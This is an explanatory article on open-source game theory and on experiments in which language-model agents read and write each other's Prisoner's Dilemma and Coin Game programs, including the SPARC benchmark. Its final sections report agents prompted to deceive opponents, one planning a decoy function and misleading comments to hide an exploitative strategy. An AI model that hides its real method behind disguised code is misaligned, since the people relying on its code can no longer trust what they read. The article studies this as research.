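# Experiments with language-model agents given access to each other's code or commitments

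## How reading code or signing contracts can make cooperation rational

Open-source game theory studies players who can read one another's decision rules before anyone acts. The players are usually computer programs. Its central result is that two self-interested programs can cooperate in situations where self-interested players without that access would not. In a related body of theory, players reach similar outcomes through agreements that an outside party enforces. Economists and computer scientists have worked on the mathematics since the 1980s, mostly with imaginary programs a few lines long. Language models have made it possible to study these situations experimentally, because models can write programs and read each other's, or negotiate an agreement and then act under it. Since 2025, several research groups have set up such experiments, often using the Prisoner's Dilemma.

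### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the open-source game

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each decide once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. Each cares only about their own points. In the table, the row player's points come first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

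Game theorists label the payoffs T (temptation) = 5 for defecting on a cooperator, R (reward) = 3 for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) = 1 for mutual defection and S (the "sucker's payoff") = 0 for cooperating with a defector. Any game with T > R > P > S has the same structure.

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting earns more in both cases, so game theorists say that it dominates. Two players who reason this way get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice.

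The argument holds the other player's action fixed while comparing the two options. The familiar way to break that assumption is to repeat the game. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (2007) restates the known result that patient players who meet repeatedly can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what they could secure alone, because they can punish a defection in later rounds. A game played only once has no later rounds, so players cannot rely on this threat.

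An open-source game puts the dependence inside a single round. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma as the base game. Instead of choosing an action, each player submits a program, which receives the source code of the other player's program and then outputs an action in the base game. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gave the matching solution concept its name and definition. Write p_1, …, p_n for the programs that n players submit, and U_i(p_1, …, p_n) for the payoff that player i can expect once a computer has run them all on one another. The list is a program equilibrium if no player i has an alternative program q with

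U_i(p_1, …, q, …, p_n) > U_i(p_1, …, p_n),

where q takes the place of p_i and all the other programs stay as they were. A program equilibrium is therefore just a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the moves are programs. What has changed is the effect of a deviation. The other programs read q, and they may act differently because of what they find in it.

All of this assumes full transparency, meaning that each program has access to the other's entire decision rule. Partial transparency needs a separate theory.

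### Comparing the text

Tennenholtz's one-line example program cooperates if the opponent's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call it CliqueBot and trace it to papers by Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard in the 1980s. Two CliqueBots have matching texts, so they cooperate and earn 3 each. If one player submits any other program, the remaining CliqueBot defects and that player can earn at most 1, so neither player gains by switching.

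Readable code can make many bargains enforceable besides mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem: for any base game, the payoffs that program equilibria can reach are exactly those that are feasible and give each player at least their threat point, the amount that the others can hold them down to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the threat point is 1. Caspar Oesterheld of Carnegie Mellon University gives a lopsided example in an interview with Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. One player can submit a program that cooperates 60% of the time, and only with an opponent whose program always cooperates under the same scheme. With the payoffs above, the player who always cooperates gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points and the other gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8. The deal is stable because the exploited player would get only 1 by refusing it. The theorem doesn't determine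 which bargain the players will reach.

CliqueBot cooperates only with programs whose text exactly matches its own, so an extra space in one program, or a harmless rewording such as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate", can turn cooperation into mutual defection. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes two agents that defect on each other only because one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Players who can talk beforehand may agree on a text to submit, but programmers who work separately, perhaps years apart and on software that does much more than play one game, are unlikely to write identical files.

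Looser tests, which only check whether an opponent's code contains certain text, can be fooled. Filan remembers a tournament in which many programs cooperated with any opponent whose code contained a string that amounted to a promise of cooperation. Oesterheld recalls an earlier tournament in which the winning program contained the words that other programs checked for but defected anyway.

### Proving a fact about the opponent

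A sturdier program tests what the opponent's code does rather than how it is worded. FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues describe, searches for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Others call this design DUPOC or DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can translate statements about any program's output into statements of arithmetic. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects on it, so it never receives the payoff of 0.

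Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, but this result is much less obvious, because each has to establish what the other will do, which depends on what the other establishes about it, and so on without end. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty to predict the outcome, with around five minutes for discussion in small groups. About 95% predicted that the search would run out and the programs would defect.

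The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. Suppose that a formal system can prove, for some statement P, the conditional "if there is a proof of P, then P is true". By the theorem, the system can then prove P itself. A consistent system can therefore prove the conditional only for statements that it can prove anyway, which is surprising because the conditional seems obvious for every P. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a closely related result.

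Now let P be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". A reader can verify the conditional from FairBot's code. If a proof of P exists, the search finds it, FairBot cooperates, and P is true. This argument proves the conditional, so by Löb's theorem P has a proof. Both searches find it, and both programs cooperate.

Critch and colleagues explain how the underlying proof avoids the infinite regress by using a sentence that refers to itself: "If this sentence is verified, then the agents will cooperate." If the agents could verify this sentence, they could also verify mutual cooperation, and their code would then make them cooperate. So the sentence is true, and this reasoning can be written out as a formal verification of it, which means the agents will cooperate.

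Whether two copies of a program cooperate can depend on which outcome they try to prove. Critch and colleagues also study a mirror image of FairBot, a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. Two copies of this program defect even though each cooperates by default, because by the same theorem they find a proof of mutual defection. Both designs create a self-fulfilling prophecy, so the programmer should choose the one that leads to cooperation.

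FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everybody, and so gets 3 points when it could get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a defect and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but exploits CooperateBot. Oesterheld is less sure that FairBot's leniency is a mistake. He tells Filan that a strategic opponent could randomise between CooperateBot and a second program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. A program that exploits CooperateBot would then face defection whenever the opponent used the second program.

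The results so far assume that FairBot can search for proofs forever, which no computer can do. A usable version stops after checking all proofs up to some length k. Critch and colleagues use a bounded form of Löb's theorem to show that two such programs still cooperate if k is large enough. With a small k, a program can't prove even obvious facts. Their mirror-image program defects only if it finds a proof that the other program will defect. When limited to proofs of ten characters, it cooperates with a program that always defects, because a proof of that defection takes more than ten characters.

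The main objection to proof-based cooperation is therefore the amount of computation it requires. Going through candidate proofs in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that a program can search in a better order. If the proof of mutual cooperation is first in the list, two copies of the program finish in a fraction of a second. They conjectured that a heuristic version would run on an ordinary retail computer. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, still call completing the search computationally impractical. They used machine-checked proofs to determine how their proof-searching programs play, without running the programs. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, had earlier built a model that discounts payoffs by the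 computation a program uses. Under such a rule, a long search would reduce the gains from cooperation.

Some difficulties would remain even with a faster search. Duclaux and colleagues construct a program that searches for a proof that it is facing one particular opponent, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Against FairBot the search fails, so the program cooperates. FairBot can confirm this only by proving that the search fails, and it is an open problem in logic whether such a proof fits within the same length limit. FairBot may therefore defect against a program that cooperates with it. For many other programs, nobody knows how to prove anything useful. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the example of large neural networks, whose outputs may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about. Language models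 are large neural networks, so this objection applies to any plan to have them prove things about each other's weights. It matters less when a model writes a short, ordinary program to play on its behalf.

### Simulating the opponent

Running a program is usually easier than proving something about it. The obvious design runs the opponent's program with its own code as input and copies the resulting action. When two programs of this design meet, each simulation starts another, and neither program ever returns an action. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this by adding a random chance of stopping. With some small probability e, the program cooperates without looking at the opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent and copies the result. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the other player's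 previous move. Here the earlier rounds take place inside the simulation.

When two copies of this grounded simulation program meet, the first either cooperates at once or runs the second, which either cooperates at once or runs the first again. Each step has the same chance e > 0 of stopping the chain, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last program run cooperates, and each earlier one copies the move of the program it ran. Two copies therefore always cooperate, however small e is.

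Whether a player could do better with another program depends on e. Suppose the opponent keeps the grounded program while the deviator switches to one that defects on it with a small probability d. In the real game the deviator's occasional defection turns a payoff of R into T, a gain of T − R = 2 that comes with probability d. But the grounded program simulates the deviator with probability 1 − e, and that simulated run also defects with probability d. The grounded program then copies the defection, which turns the deviator's R into S, a loss of R − S = 3 with probability (1 − e)d. Cases in which both things happen at once have a probability of order d² and hardly matter when d is small. The deviation fails to pay if

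T − R ≤ (1 − e)(R − S), that is, 2 ≤ 3(1 − e), or e ≤ 1/3.

For larger d, we need the deviator's full expected score, which with these payoffs is 3 − (1 − 3e)d − (1 − e)d². When e is at most 1/3, neither subtracted term can be negative, so no amount of defection earns more than the 3 points from cooperating. Just above that limit, occasional defection pays but constant defection does not. At e = 0.4, a program that defects one time in six earns about 3.02, while one that always defects earns only 2.6. Constant defection pays only once e exceeds 1/2. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives the limit as 2/3 for a Prisoner's Dilemma in which T is 4 and the other payoffs are the same as here. The inequality gives the same limit, since defecting against a cooperator then gains only 1 point.

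Against an opponent that always defects, the grounded program still cooperates with probability e, so the defector gets 1 + 4e on average and the grounded program gets 1 − e. A smaller e reduces this loss but takes more computing time, because it lengthens the chain of simulations. When two copies of the program meet, the chain contains (1 − e)/e simulations on average.

| e | Average simulations between copies | Score of a constant defector | Score of the grounded program against it | Are two copies in equilibrium? |
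|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.04 | 0.99 | yes |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.40 | 0.90 | yes |
| 1/3 | 2 | 2.33 | 0.67 | yes, just |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.60 | 0.60 | no |

Filan finds the long chains of calls wasteful. Oesterheld largely agrees and suggests that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and compute the answer without making all the calls.

With three or more players, endless simulation is a problem again. A program that checks two opponents stops with probability e and otherwise simulates both, so each run starts 2 − 2e new ones on average. When e is below 1/2, that average is above one, and the number of running programs tends to grow without limit. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs one shared sequence of random numbers. The sequence fixes how deep the simulation goes, and each simulated program receives a shortened version of it, so every branch ends.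 With shared randomness, their programs can support any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than the threat point. Cooper and colleagues also prove that without it, no program that works by simulation can support the full range of payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem.

Programmers do not all have to choose the same approach. Oesterheld proves that FairBot, a suitably adjusted PrudentBot and the grounded simulation program all cooperate with one another, and that each such pairing is an equilibrium if e is small enough. CliqueBot, however, defects against all of them. FairBot and PrudentBot defect against it too, and the grounded program nearly always does. The result is encouraging for agents from different developers, but it covers only programs already built to cooperate with those that cooperate in return.

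### Mutual defection does not go away

None of these programs stops mutual defection from being an equilibrium. If one player submits a program that defects whatever it reads, the other player's best reply is to defect too. Two such programs are therefore in equilibrium in the open-source game, just as mutual defection is in the base game. More generally, Duclaux and colleagues state that every Nash equilibrium of the base game in which players do not randomise survives as a program equilibrium. Players may therefore fail to reach a cooperative equilibrium even when one exists.

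One common way to study which equilibrium a population reaches is replicator dynamics, a model of selection in which types that earn more than the population average grow in share. Let x_i be the share of type i, let x be the list of all the shares, and let A be the table of payoffs that each type earns against each other type. Then

rate of change of x_i = x_i [(Ax)_i − x′Ax].

Here (Ax)_i is type i's expected payoff against a randomly drawn member of the population, and x′Ax is the population's average payoff.

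In the base game, this process eliminates cooperators. If a share x of the population always cooperates and the rest always defect, cooperators earn 3x and defectors earn 1 + 4x, which is more at every x. If FairBots replace the cooperators, they earn 3 against each other and 1 against defectors, while defectors earn 1 against everybody. The FairBots' share therefore grows from any starting point above zero, though very slowly while they are rare. CliqueBots do as well as FairBots, provided they all have the same text. The grounded simulation program loses some payoff to each defector it meets, so its share grows only if it already exceeds e/(2 − 3e), which is about 6% at e = 0.1 and a third at e = 1/3.

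Duclaux and colleagues ran the same kind of selection on a library of eight programs, among them FairBot, CooperateBot and a program that always defects, with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. Full mutual defection was one of the equilibria they found, but every population they simulated from a random starting mix ended in full cooperation. In some runs only FairBot survived, and in most it survived alongside CooperateBot and a simulation-based program. When they enlarged the library to ten programs, 97.5% of populations ended in full cooperation. This is decent evidence that selection favours conditional cooperators once they are present in some numbers. However, the researchers picked the programs, and selection can't spread FairBot in a population where nobody ever writes it.

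### Promises, contracts and mediators

Submitting a program is one form of commitment, a restriction on an agent's later actions that the agent cannot drop. A player who has submitted FairBot cannot withdraw it after seeing that the opponent will cooperate. Without this commitment, reading the code would be useless, because a player could show one program and run another.

Cheap talk, by contrast, consists of messages or promises that players can send or break without changing their payoffs. Defection still dominates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma even after two players agree to cooperate, so talk alone cannot make cooperation an equilibrium. When a game has several equilibria, talk can help players settle on one, for instance by agreeing on the exact text of CliqueBot.

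A contract is an agreement, accepted by all players and enforced by the environment, that attaches transfers or penalties to actions. Because it changes the payoffs, a fine of more than 2 points for defecting would make cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is then no longer an equilibrium, and neither player has to understand the other's code. The difficulty is instead getting everyone to sign and having someone who can collect the fine. Critch and colleagues describe a "cooperative affidavit", which resembles a contract but is not enforced. Two institutions that have inspected each other's policies sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. If it works, it does so because each institution already has a FairBot-like policy of cooperating once it can tell that the other will.

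A mediator is a third party with a published rule that acts for every player who delegates to it. The rule might be to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone, which protects players much as CliqueBot does but without comparing program texts. Because the rule sets the conditions for cooperating, each player decides only whether to delegate. In Tennenholtz's model, players write those conditions into their own programs and the computer only runs them, though he remarks that the computer may be viewed as a mediator.

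## Can a language model tell from code whether a program will cooperate?

A program that cooperates only with cooperative opponents needs some way to recognise them. Theorists have proposed text comparison, proof and simulation, each with well-defined limits. A language model can instead read the opponent's code as a programmer would and judge whether it will cooperate, though it may be wrong. Before models could do this, programmers tried to write programs that judged each other, with mixed results.

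### Two tournaments between programs written by people

In 2013 a member of the online forum LessWrong ran a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma tournament for programs that received each other's source code. Each entrant submitted one function written in the programming language Scheme. The function played every other entry once and had ten seconds to return "C" to cooperate or "D" to defect. If it crashed or ran out of time, it was scored as if it had cooperated, but its opponent was scored as if it had faced a defector, so failing to answer never earned more than defecting. The organiser offered the winner half a bitcoin and encouraged entrants to discuss how to achieve mutual cooperation.

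*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* lists Margaret Sy as the winner among 21 entries, with 39 points, followed by rpglover64 (38) and THE BLACK KNIGHT (36). All three submitted programs that ignored the opponent's code and chose at random. Sy's defected about 80% of the time.

Luck played a large part in that ranking. Three programs that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28, although they behaved identically. One commenter ran the tournament another 100 times and averaged the scores. Sy dropped to third, and the other two random players to sixth and seventh. Entrants called Quinn and selbram took the top two places. In the original run, selbram's program had defected in every match, and Quinn's had defected against everybody except the three unconditional cooperators.

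The entrants gave several reasons why access to the code had helped so little. Many of their programs ran the opponent's code instead of analysing it, but an opponent that plays at random may cooperate in a single trial run and then defect in the match. Repeated trials would have exposed such opponents, but at least one entrant had not expected enough random players to make programming this worthwhile. Other entries had bugs. One crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that used Scheme's command for running code. The last-placed program searched the opponent's code for particular words. It cooperated with selbram's program because the code contained "quine", the term for a program that reproduces its own text. It would also have cooperated with a bare defector, whose code contained none of the words it checked for.

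Some entrants also set out to mislead. Quinn wrote a program that cooperated with unconditional cooperators, hoping to trick programs that tested opponents against such a cooperator. Another entrant announced a program that would cooperate only with opponents that passed this test, then submitted one that defected against exactly those opponents.

A successor tournament in 2014 made simulation a built-in tool. Entrants wrote their programs in Haskell, and each match lasted 100 rounds. A program could not see its opponent's code, but it could run the opponent from any history of play it chose and observe the next move. Time limits on these trial runs kept programs from simulating each other forever, much as random stopping does in Oesterheld's grounded program. The organiser repeatedly eliminated the lower-scoring half of the eleven entries until the contest ended, and ran the contest 1,000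 times.

Cooperation did much better this time. In 963 of the 1,000 contests, the same three programs tied for first place after cooperating with each other throughout the final. All three used simulation to find out whether the opponent would punish a defection. They generally cooperated if it would and defected if it wouldn't.

Simulation may not deserve most of the credit, because the organiser had also introduced repeated rounds, which make retaliation possible. A program called SimHatingTitForTat, which didn't simulate, had the second-highest average score in the opening stage. It played tit for tat with any opponent that had done the same so far. Simulation probably helped most near the end of a match, when a program could check whether its opponent was about to defect. Even that was not foolproof, and in 32 contests an entry called TatForTit won by defecting one round before the end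 against an opponent that was still cooperating.

### The SPARC benchmark

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can judge a program by reading it. Their benchmark, SPARC, contains 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, taken from the public Python library Axelrod. The strategies range from 23 to 278 lines of code and average 76. 154 are deterministic and 85 involve chance.

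The model is given a strategy's code and has to predict whether it will cooperate in all of 10 rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found the correct answers by running each strategy against such an opponent and labeling it "not cooperative" if it defected even once.

The experiment used two prompts for the prediction. With the zero-shot prompt, the model had to answer only "yes" or "no". With the chain-of-thought prompt, it reasoned step by step before answering. Reasoning models, which reason step by step without being asked, received only the zero-shot prompt.

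A model might recognise a strategy from its name or comments without following the logic, so the researchers also prepared two altered versions of the code. The masked version had no comments and used meaningless class names. The obfuscated version also used random strings as variable and function names. About 2% of the obfuscated programs still contained traces of the strategy's original name.

| Model | Prompt | Original code | Masked | Obfuscated |
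|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | zero-shot | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | zero-shot | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | zero-shot | 78.4% | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | chain of thought | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | zero-shot | 81.7% | 77.2% | 72.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | chain of thought | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | zero-shot | 60.2% | 63.5% | 60.6% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | chain of thought | 82.2% | 78.8% | 68.9% |
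| Mistral Small | zero-shot | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |
| Mistral Small | chain of thought | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |

OpenAI's o4-mini had the best scores, misjudging about 29 of the 239 masked programs. The standard error of its score is about 2 percentage points, so the order of the top few models isn't reliable. Reasoning had a much clearer effect. Mistral Small did worse than chance when it had to answer at once, and nearly doubled its score on the original code when it could reason first.

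Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the effect of obfuscation as minor, which is fair for the strongest models. But GPT-4.1 Nano lost 13 points with chain-of-thought prompting, which suggests that weaker models relied more on names. Even the strong models may have seen these strategies during training, since the library is public, and renaming the variables would not necessarily hide a familiar structure.

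The models were also significantly less accurate on stochastic programs. Some of those errors may be unavoidable. If each label comes from a single run of 10 rounds, as the paper's description suggests, the correct answer depends partly on chance. A program with a 7% chance of defecting in each round has about a 48% chance of getting through all 10 without defecting, so even a model that understood the code perfectly could do little better than guess its label.

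These are all 2025 models, and nobody appears to have published SPARC scores for their successors. The closest newer evidence comes from a harder task, in which the model never sees the code. In *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026), twelve models watched a hidden program play a game, designed opponents to test it, and then wrote a program meant to behave the same way. There were 75 hidden programs across five games, including poker and a tank-battle game. The researchers measured how much of the gap between a simple starter program's moves and the hidden program's moves each reconstruction closed. GPT-5 closed 72% of the gap on average, and the weakest model closed 34%. Complete success was rare. GPT-5.5, on a low reasoning setting, closed at least 99% of the gap for only 7 of the 75 programs. The reconstructed code also helped models, especially weaker ones, write programs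 to beat the hidden programs.

Newer models are also better at strategic play in general. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), ten models played 27 games for which the researchers had computed exact equilibrium strategies, and the frontier models broke even against those strategies. Current models would therefore probably beat o4-mini on SPARC, though neither experiment measures how well models read code.

### How accurate a reader has to be

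Whether 88% accuracy is enough depends on how much mistakes lower a player's payoff. A simple calculation, which is not in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's paper, gives a rough answer for the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose a "reader" cooperates if it judges its opponent to be another reader and defects if it judges the opponent to be a defector. Each judgment is correct with probability p, and the two players' errors are independent.

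When two readers meet, both judge correctly with probability p² and get 3 each. With probability p(1 − p), the first reader defects by mistake against a cooperating partner and gets 5. The reverse mistake is equally likely and leaves it with 0. Both are wrong with probability (1 − p)², and then each gets 1. A reader's average payoff is therefore

3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p².

A defector facing a reader gets 1 if the reader recognises it and 5 if not, which averages 5 − 4p. In a population made up almost entirely of readers, reading earns more than defecting if

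1 + 3p − p² > 5 − 4p, that is, p > (7 − √33)/2 ≈ 0.63.

Passing this threshold protects an established population of readers, but readers who are still rare mostly meet defectors and sometimes cooperate with them by mistake. They average p in those meetings, less than the 1 that defectors get from each other. Readers can therefore spread only once their share of the population reaches the value in the last column of the table.

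| Accuracy p | Reader against reader | Defector against reader | Share of readers needed to spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.44 | 2.60 | cannot spread |
| 0.70 | 2.61 | 2.20 | 42% |
| 0.80 | 2.76 | 1.80 | 17% |
| 0.88 | 2.87 | 1.48 | 8% |
| 0.95 | 2.95 | 1.20 | 3% |

If a SPARC score were a good estimate of p, models could already read code well enough in 2025 to sustain cooperation. With chain-of-thought prompting, every model in the benchmark scored above the threshold of 0.63, even on obfuscated code. At o4-mini's accuracy of 0.88, readers would earn nearly the full 3 points from each other, about twice what a defector could get from them.

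### Why a SPARC score may overstate p

A SPARC score combines a model's accuracy at recognising other readers with its accuracy at recognising defectors. A model that fails to recognise another reader loses some mutual cooperation, while one that fails to recognise a defector makes defection profitable. The score alone doesn't show how often a model makes each mistake, partly because it also depends on the share of programs with each label. If 88% of the programs were cooperative, a model could score 88% by answering "yes" every time, and a defector would then get 5 points from it in every game.

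Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner do not report the base rate of cooperative labels. Such labels are probably common, because many well-known strategies never defect first. The Axelrod documentation's *Background to Axelrod’s Tournament* calls these strategies "nice" and gives tit for tat as an example. A nice strategy never defects against an opponent that always cooperates. If Mistral Small gave nearly the same answer to every question, its weak zero-shot score of 40% on the original code would also imply a split of roughly 60 to 40. This is only a guess, but someone could check it by running the public library again.

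The conclusion can hold without an even split. If every error behind a score of 88% came from mistaking a defector for a cooperator, reading would still earn more than defecting as long as non-cooperative programs made up more than 24% of the sample. With a 60–40 split, the model would recognise at least 70% of defectors, and a defector could average at most 2.2 points against it. The omission of the base rate is therefore important, but it probably doesn't overturn the conclusion.

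Deception is a more serious problem, because nobody wrote the SPARC programs to fool a reader. Obfuscation removes helpful names without adding misleading ones, and the prompt warned the models that the names were meaningless. A dishonest programmer could label a defecting branch as cooperation, or hide the defection behind a condition that looks harmless. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked models to write deceptive programs in a separate experiment, but did not add those programs to SPARC.

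Under the same payoffs, a disguised defector that fools a reader with probability f averages 1 + 4f points. Readers who recognise each other 88% of the time average 2.87 points, so the defector scores higher than they do once f exceeds about 0.47. SPARC does not estimate f.

Readers could protect themselves by treating any unclear program as a defector. If this lowered their chance of recognising each other to 75% but raised their chance of catching defectors to 99%, they would still earn 2.69 from each other, while a defector would get only 1.04. Under these payoffs, readers lose little by being suspicious, provided that cooperative programmers write code that is easy to understand. One commenter on the 2013 tournament pointed out that they have good reason to do so. By Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, no method can correctly determine what every possible program will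 do, but a programmer can choose to write one that is easy to analyse.

An agent that can run code can also defend itself by running the other program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner produced their labels by running the programs, and a model that could do the same could label every deterministic program correctly. This method is less reliable if the program can detect whether it is in a trial or a real match. Quinn tried to build such a check into the 2013 entry, but it never took effect.

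In an open-source game, an agent reading its opponent's code needs to predict whether the opponent will cooperate with the agent, which is harder when the opponent is reading the agent's code too. Even without deception, SPARC doesn't test this, because its label records how a program treats an unconditional cooperator. Quinn's program would pass the equivalent one-shot test because it cooperated with unconditional cooperators, even though it defected against all other opponents.

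The Axelrod strategies generally respond to an opponent's past moves, so a model can trace what they will do round by round. Programs that respond to each other's code can be very hard to analyse, even when they are short. FairBot and its mirror image, which cooperates by default, are each a few lines long, but the result of pairing them was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues proved it in November 2026. A model might predict such outcomes correctly without proving them, but SPARC does not test this.

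## Programs that language models write when the opponent can read them

SPARC tests whether a model can judge a program, but to play an open-source game, a model must also write one, knowing that the opponent will read it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner studied this in two further experiments. In one, pairs of language-model agents wrote programs, read each other's code and revised their own. In the other, the researchers used payoffs from similar games to work out which types of agent would spread through a population. Both experiments used self-play, with every agent a copy of Kimi-K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, though paired agents often had different instructions.

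### Ten rounds of writing and rewriting

Each pair of agents met for 10 "meta-rounds". In each one, each agent wrote a strategy in ordinary English and then, given a second prompt, turned it into a single Python function. The two functions played the base game against each other for 10 rounds, and both agents saw the results before the next meta-round. The researchers ran every pairing 10 times.

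The agents could read each other's code at two points. While planning, the model saw the program its opponent had submitted in the previous meta-round, along with the history of all earlier ones. During play, its function received the text of the opponent's current program and could analyse it before choosing a move. Only the access during play fits Tennenholtz's definition of an open-source game, because it lets a program respond to a change the opponent has just made.

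The two base games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a small grid whose edges wrap around. The grid always holds one red and one blue coin. A player gets 1 point for collecting either coin, but taking the opponent's colour also costs the opponent 2 points. Players are therefore tempted to take whichever coin is nearer, even though taking the opponent's colour lowers their combined score by 1. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner included the Coin Game because it requires a model to work out how to move and share space, whereas training data contain many strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

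Agents came in three types, which differed only in their instructions:

- Payoff-maximising agents were to get the highest score they could and defend it against attempts to reduce it.
- Cooperative agents were also to maximise their own score, but in the most cooperative way available, without deceiving or harming the opponent. They could defend themselves against exploitation.
- Deceptive agents were to maximise their score and consider misleading the opponent where this helped. The prompt reminded them that the opponent would see their code, and told them to have any deception implemented "without revealing it in the code".

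In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the prompt also gave the number of rounds in a match and the number of meta-rounds, so agents knew when the last chance to retaliate would come.

### What the programs did

All three types of agent generally scored best against cooperative agents. Payoff-maximising and deceptive agents exploited cooperative ones, but only moderately. Payoff-maximising agents were the strongest in the Coin Game, while in the Prisoner's Dilemma the ranking depended on the pairing. Deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents in either game.

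In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became shorter and less complex over the meta-rounds, and the agents settled on variants of tit for tat. This strategy is a simpler explanation for how the cooperative agents withstood deception than the idea that they detected it. A tit-for-tat player falls 5 points behind when the opponent first defects. It then defects until the opponent cooperates again, and that cooperative move gives the 5 points back. Tit for tat therefore can't finish a match more than 5 points behind, however the opponent plays. This protection comes from the record of past moves, so a player would have it even if the opponent's code were hidden.

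The researchers also measured how far each program used the opponent's code during play. To compute this score, they marked the input that contains the code and traced how that information flowed through assignments, function calls and conditions. A program that ignores the input scores low. The score doesn't measure whether the analysis is correct, so a program that only counts the lines of the opponent's code would get some credit.

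In both games this score was highest in the first meta-round and then dropped sharply. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner think that agents moved from reading code during play to responding to what they had seen in earlier meta-rounds. This makes sense, since an agent has nothing to study while planning in the first meta-round. The instructions for the Prisoner's Dilemma may also have contributed, because they suggested analysing the opponent's code with Python's ast module but did not include it among the three allowed modules.

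The researchers used GPT-4o to classify the strategies. It read an agent's plan and code, along with the opponent's plan and code from the previous meta-round, and checked for five features.

| Label | Meaning | Where it was common |
|---|---|---|
| Independent development | No visible reaction to the opponent's previous program | 9.9% of cases after the first meta-round |
| Counter measure | Defends against that program | Cooperative agents |
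| Exploitation attempt | Targets a perceived weakness in it | Deceptive agents |
| Direct imitation | Copies some of its core logic | Mainly cooperative agents, occasionally |
| Feint | Seems designed mainly to mislead | Almost only deceptive agents |

Payoff-maximising agents mixed attempts at exploitation with countermeasures. Judging by the labels, changing the instructions was enough to change the kind of program Kimi-K2 wrote.

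The 9.9% figure is less informative than it looks, because the planning prompt told each agent to begin by analysing the opponent's last program, and the judge read the resulting plan. An agent that followed its instructions would nearly always appear to be reacting to the opponent, whether or not the analysis changed its code. The judge's access to the plans raises a similar problem for feints, because the opponent never saw those plans.

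### A deceptive program in detail

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner print in full the plan and program that one deceptive agent wrote in the ninth meta-round of a Coin Game against a payoff-maximising agent. In the plan, the deceptive agent first works out that its opponent's last program followed a simple, fully predictable rule for choosing which coin to chase. It would then try each of its own possible moves, use a copy of that rule to predict the opponent's move, and pick the option with the best immediate result.

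The agent also planned to hide this method. It would include a function named "naive_greedy_move" as a decoy, describe the real method in comments as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic", and give the helper functions bland names.

Hardly any of the planned disguise made it into the program. The code has no decoy and no comments, and anyone who reads it can see the search through possible moves. The coding prompt had forbidden comments, so the model could not include the ones it had planned without breaking that instruction. A judge that reads the plan could reasonably label this program a feint, even though the code would do little to mislead an opponent.

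The program also appears to have a serious bug that passes the two coins to its prediction routine in the wrong order. On the 3-by-3 grid, this would make it predict almost every time that the opponent will head for the blue coin, whereas under the rule described in the plan, the opponent would nearly always head for the red one. The program also values the opponent's coin at 2 points and its own at 1, although the rules give 1 point for either coin and the agent was told to maximise its own score.

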